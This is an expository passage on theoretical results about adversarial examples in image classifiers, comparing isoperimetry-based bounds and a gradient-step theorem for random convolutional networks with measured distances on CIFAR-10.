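Some recent theory still assumes that the data are strongly concentrated. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), which argues that stable classifiers need many more parameters than fitting the data requires, builds on a proof that uses isoperimetry. Under that assumption, the probability outside a set expanded by ε shrinks roughly like exp(−dε²) in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images rescaled to length 1, this would mean an effective scale of about 0.02. The measured L2 scale is 7.9, or 0.28 when divided by a typical image length of 28, which is about what a sphere in 13 dimensions would have.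 A result that relies on the exp(−dε²) rate may not carry over to photographs.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) avoids this problem by applying concentration to the network's random initial weights. The input can be any fixed image, with n positions and d numbers at each, such as colour channels. The network assigns one of two labels based on the sign of its output.

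The proof rotates the d numbers at every position in the same way. Gaussian weights have no preferred direction, so rotating the input has the same statistical effect as drawing new weights for the first layer. The proof can therefore fix the network and ask whether a randomly rotated image lies near a change of label, instead of asking whether a random network changes its label near a fixed image. The sign of the output divides the rotated images into two sets. If each set contains a substantial fraction of the rotations, concentration on the space of rotations puts nearly every rotated image close to both.

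When d is even and every activation function σ is odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x), the two sets are equally large. Daniely then proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), the output is exactly zero or some input within distance

τ‖x‖ₛₚ/√(d − 2)

of the image x receives the other label. Here ‖x‖ₛₚ is the spectral norm of x written as a d × n matrix, which is at most the image's L2 length. Only the first layer has to be random. The later layers can have any weights chosen independently of it. A second theorem covers the more common ReLU activation, but it requires every layer to be random and the number of channels to grow with the size of the input.

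This theorem does not depend on an error rate or on any assumption about how photographs are distributed, but its constants are so large that the distance it guarantees is well above the benchmark budgets. For a fully connected network on a CIFAR-10 image (n = 1, d = 3,072), a 95 percent guarantee requires τ = 10.9, which gives a distance of 5.5, eleven times the L2 budget. For a convolutional network that takes three colour channels, d is 3, so the theorem does not apply. Even if it did, the formula would give a distance at least six times the length of the image.

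The actual distances in random networks are much shorter. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a single gradient step usually changes the label of a random convolutional network. For an image x of N values, most of them well away from zero, the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√N. On CIFAR-10, that is 28/55, or about 0.5, times a constant that the theorem does not specify.

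The proof relies on the random network's output being small compared with its gradient, not on concentration on the space of rotations. The output is at most some constant a, and the gradient has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by no more than C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Moving that distance against the gradient therefore lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, which makes it negative. The theorem assumes a fixed depth, layers that do not widen much, smooth activations (which excludes ReLU) and a number of channels that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions.

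Neither theorem covers trained networks. Training makes the weights depend on the data, which breaks the symmetry that Daniely's proof uses. It can also make the output large compared with the slope, in which case the other theorem's premise no longer holds. A perturbation of length 0.5 can change a random linear classifier's label on about 68 percent of CIFAR-10 images, while the network of Wu and colleagues, trained to resist attack, fails on 13.9 percent at the same length.
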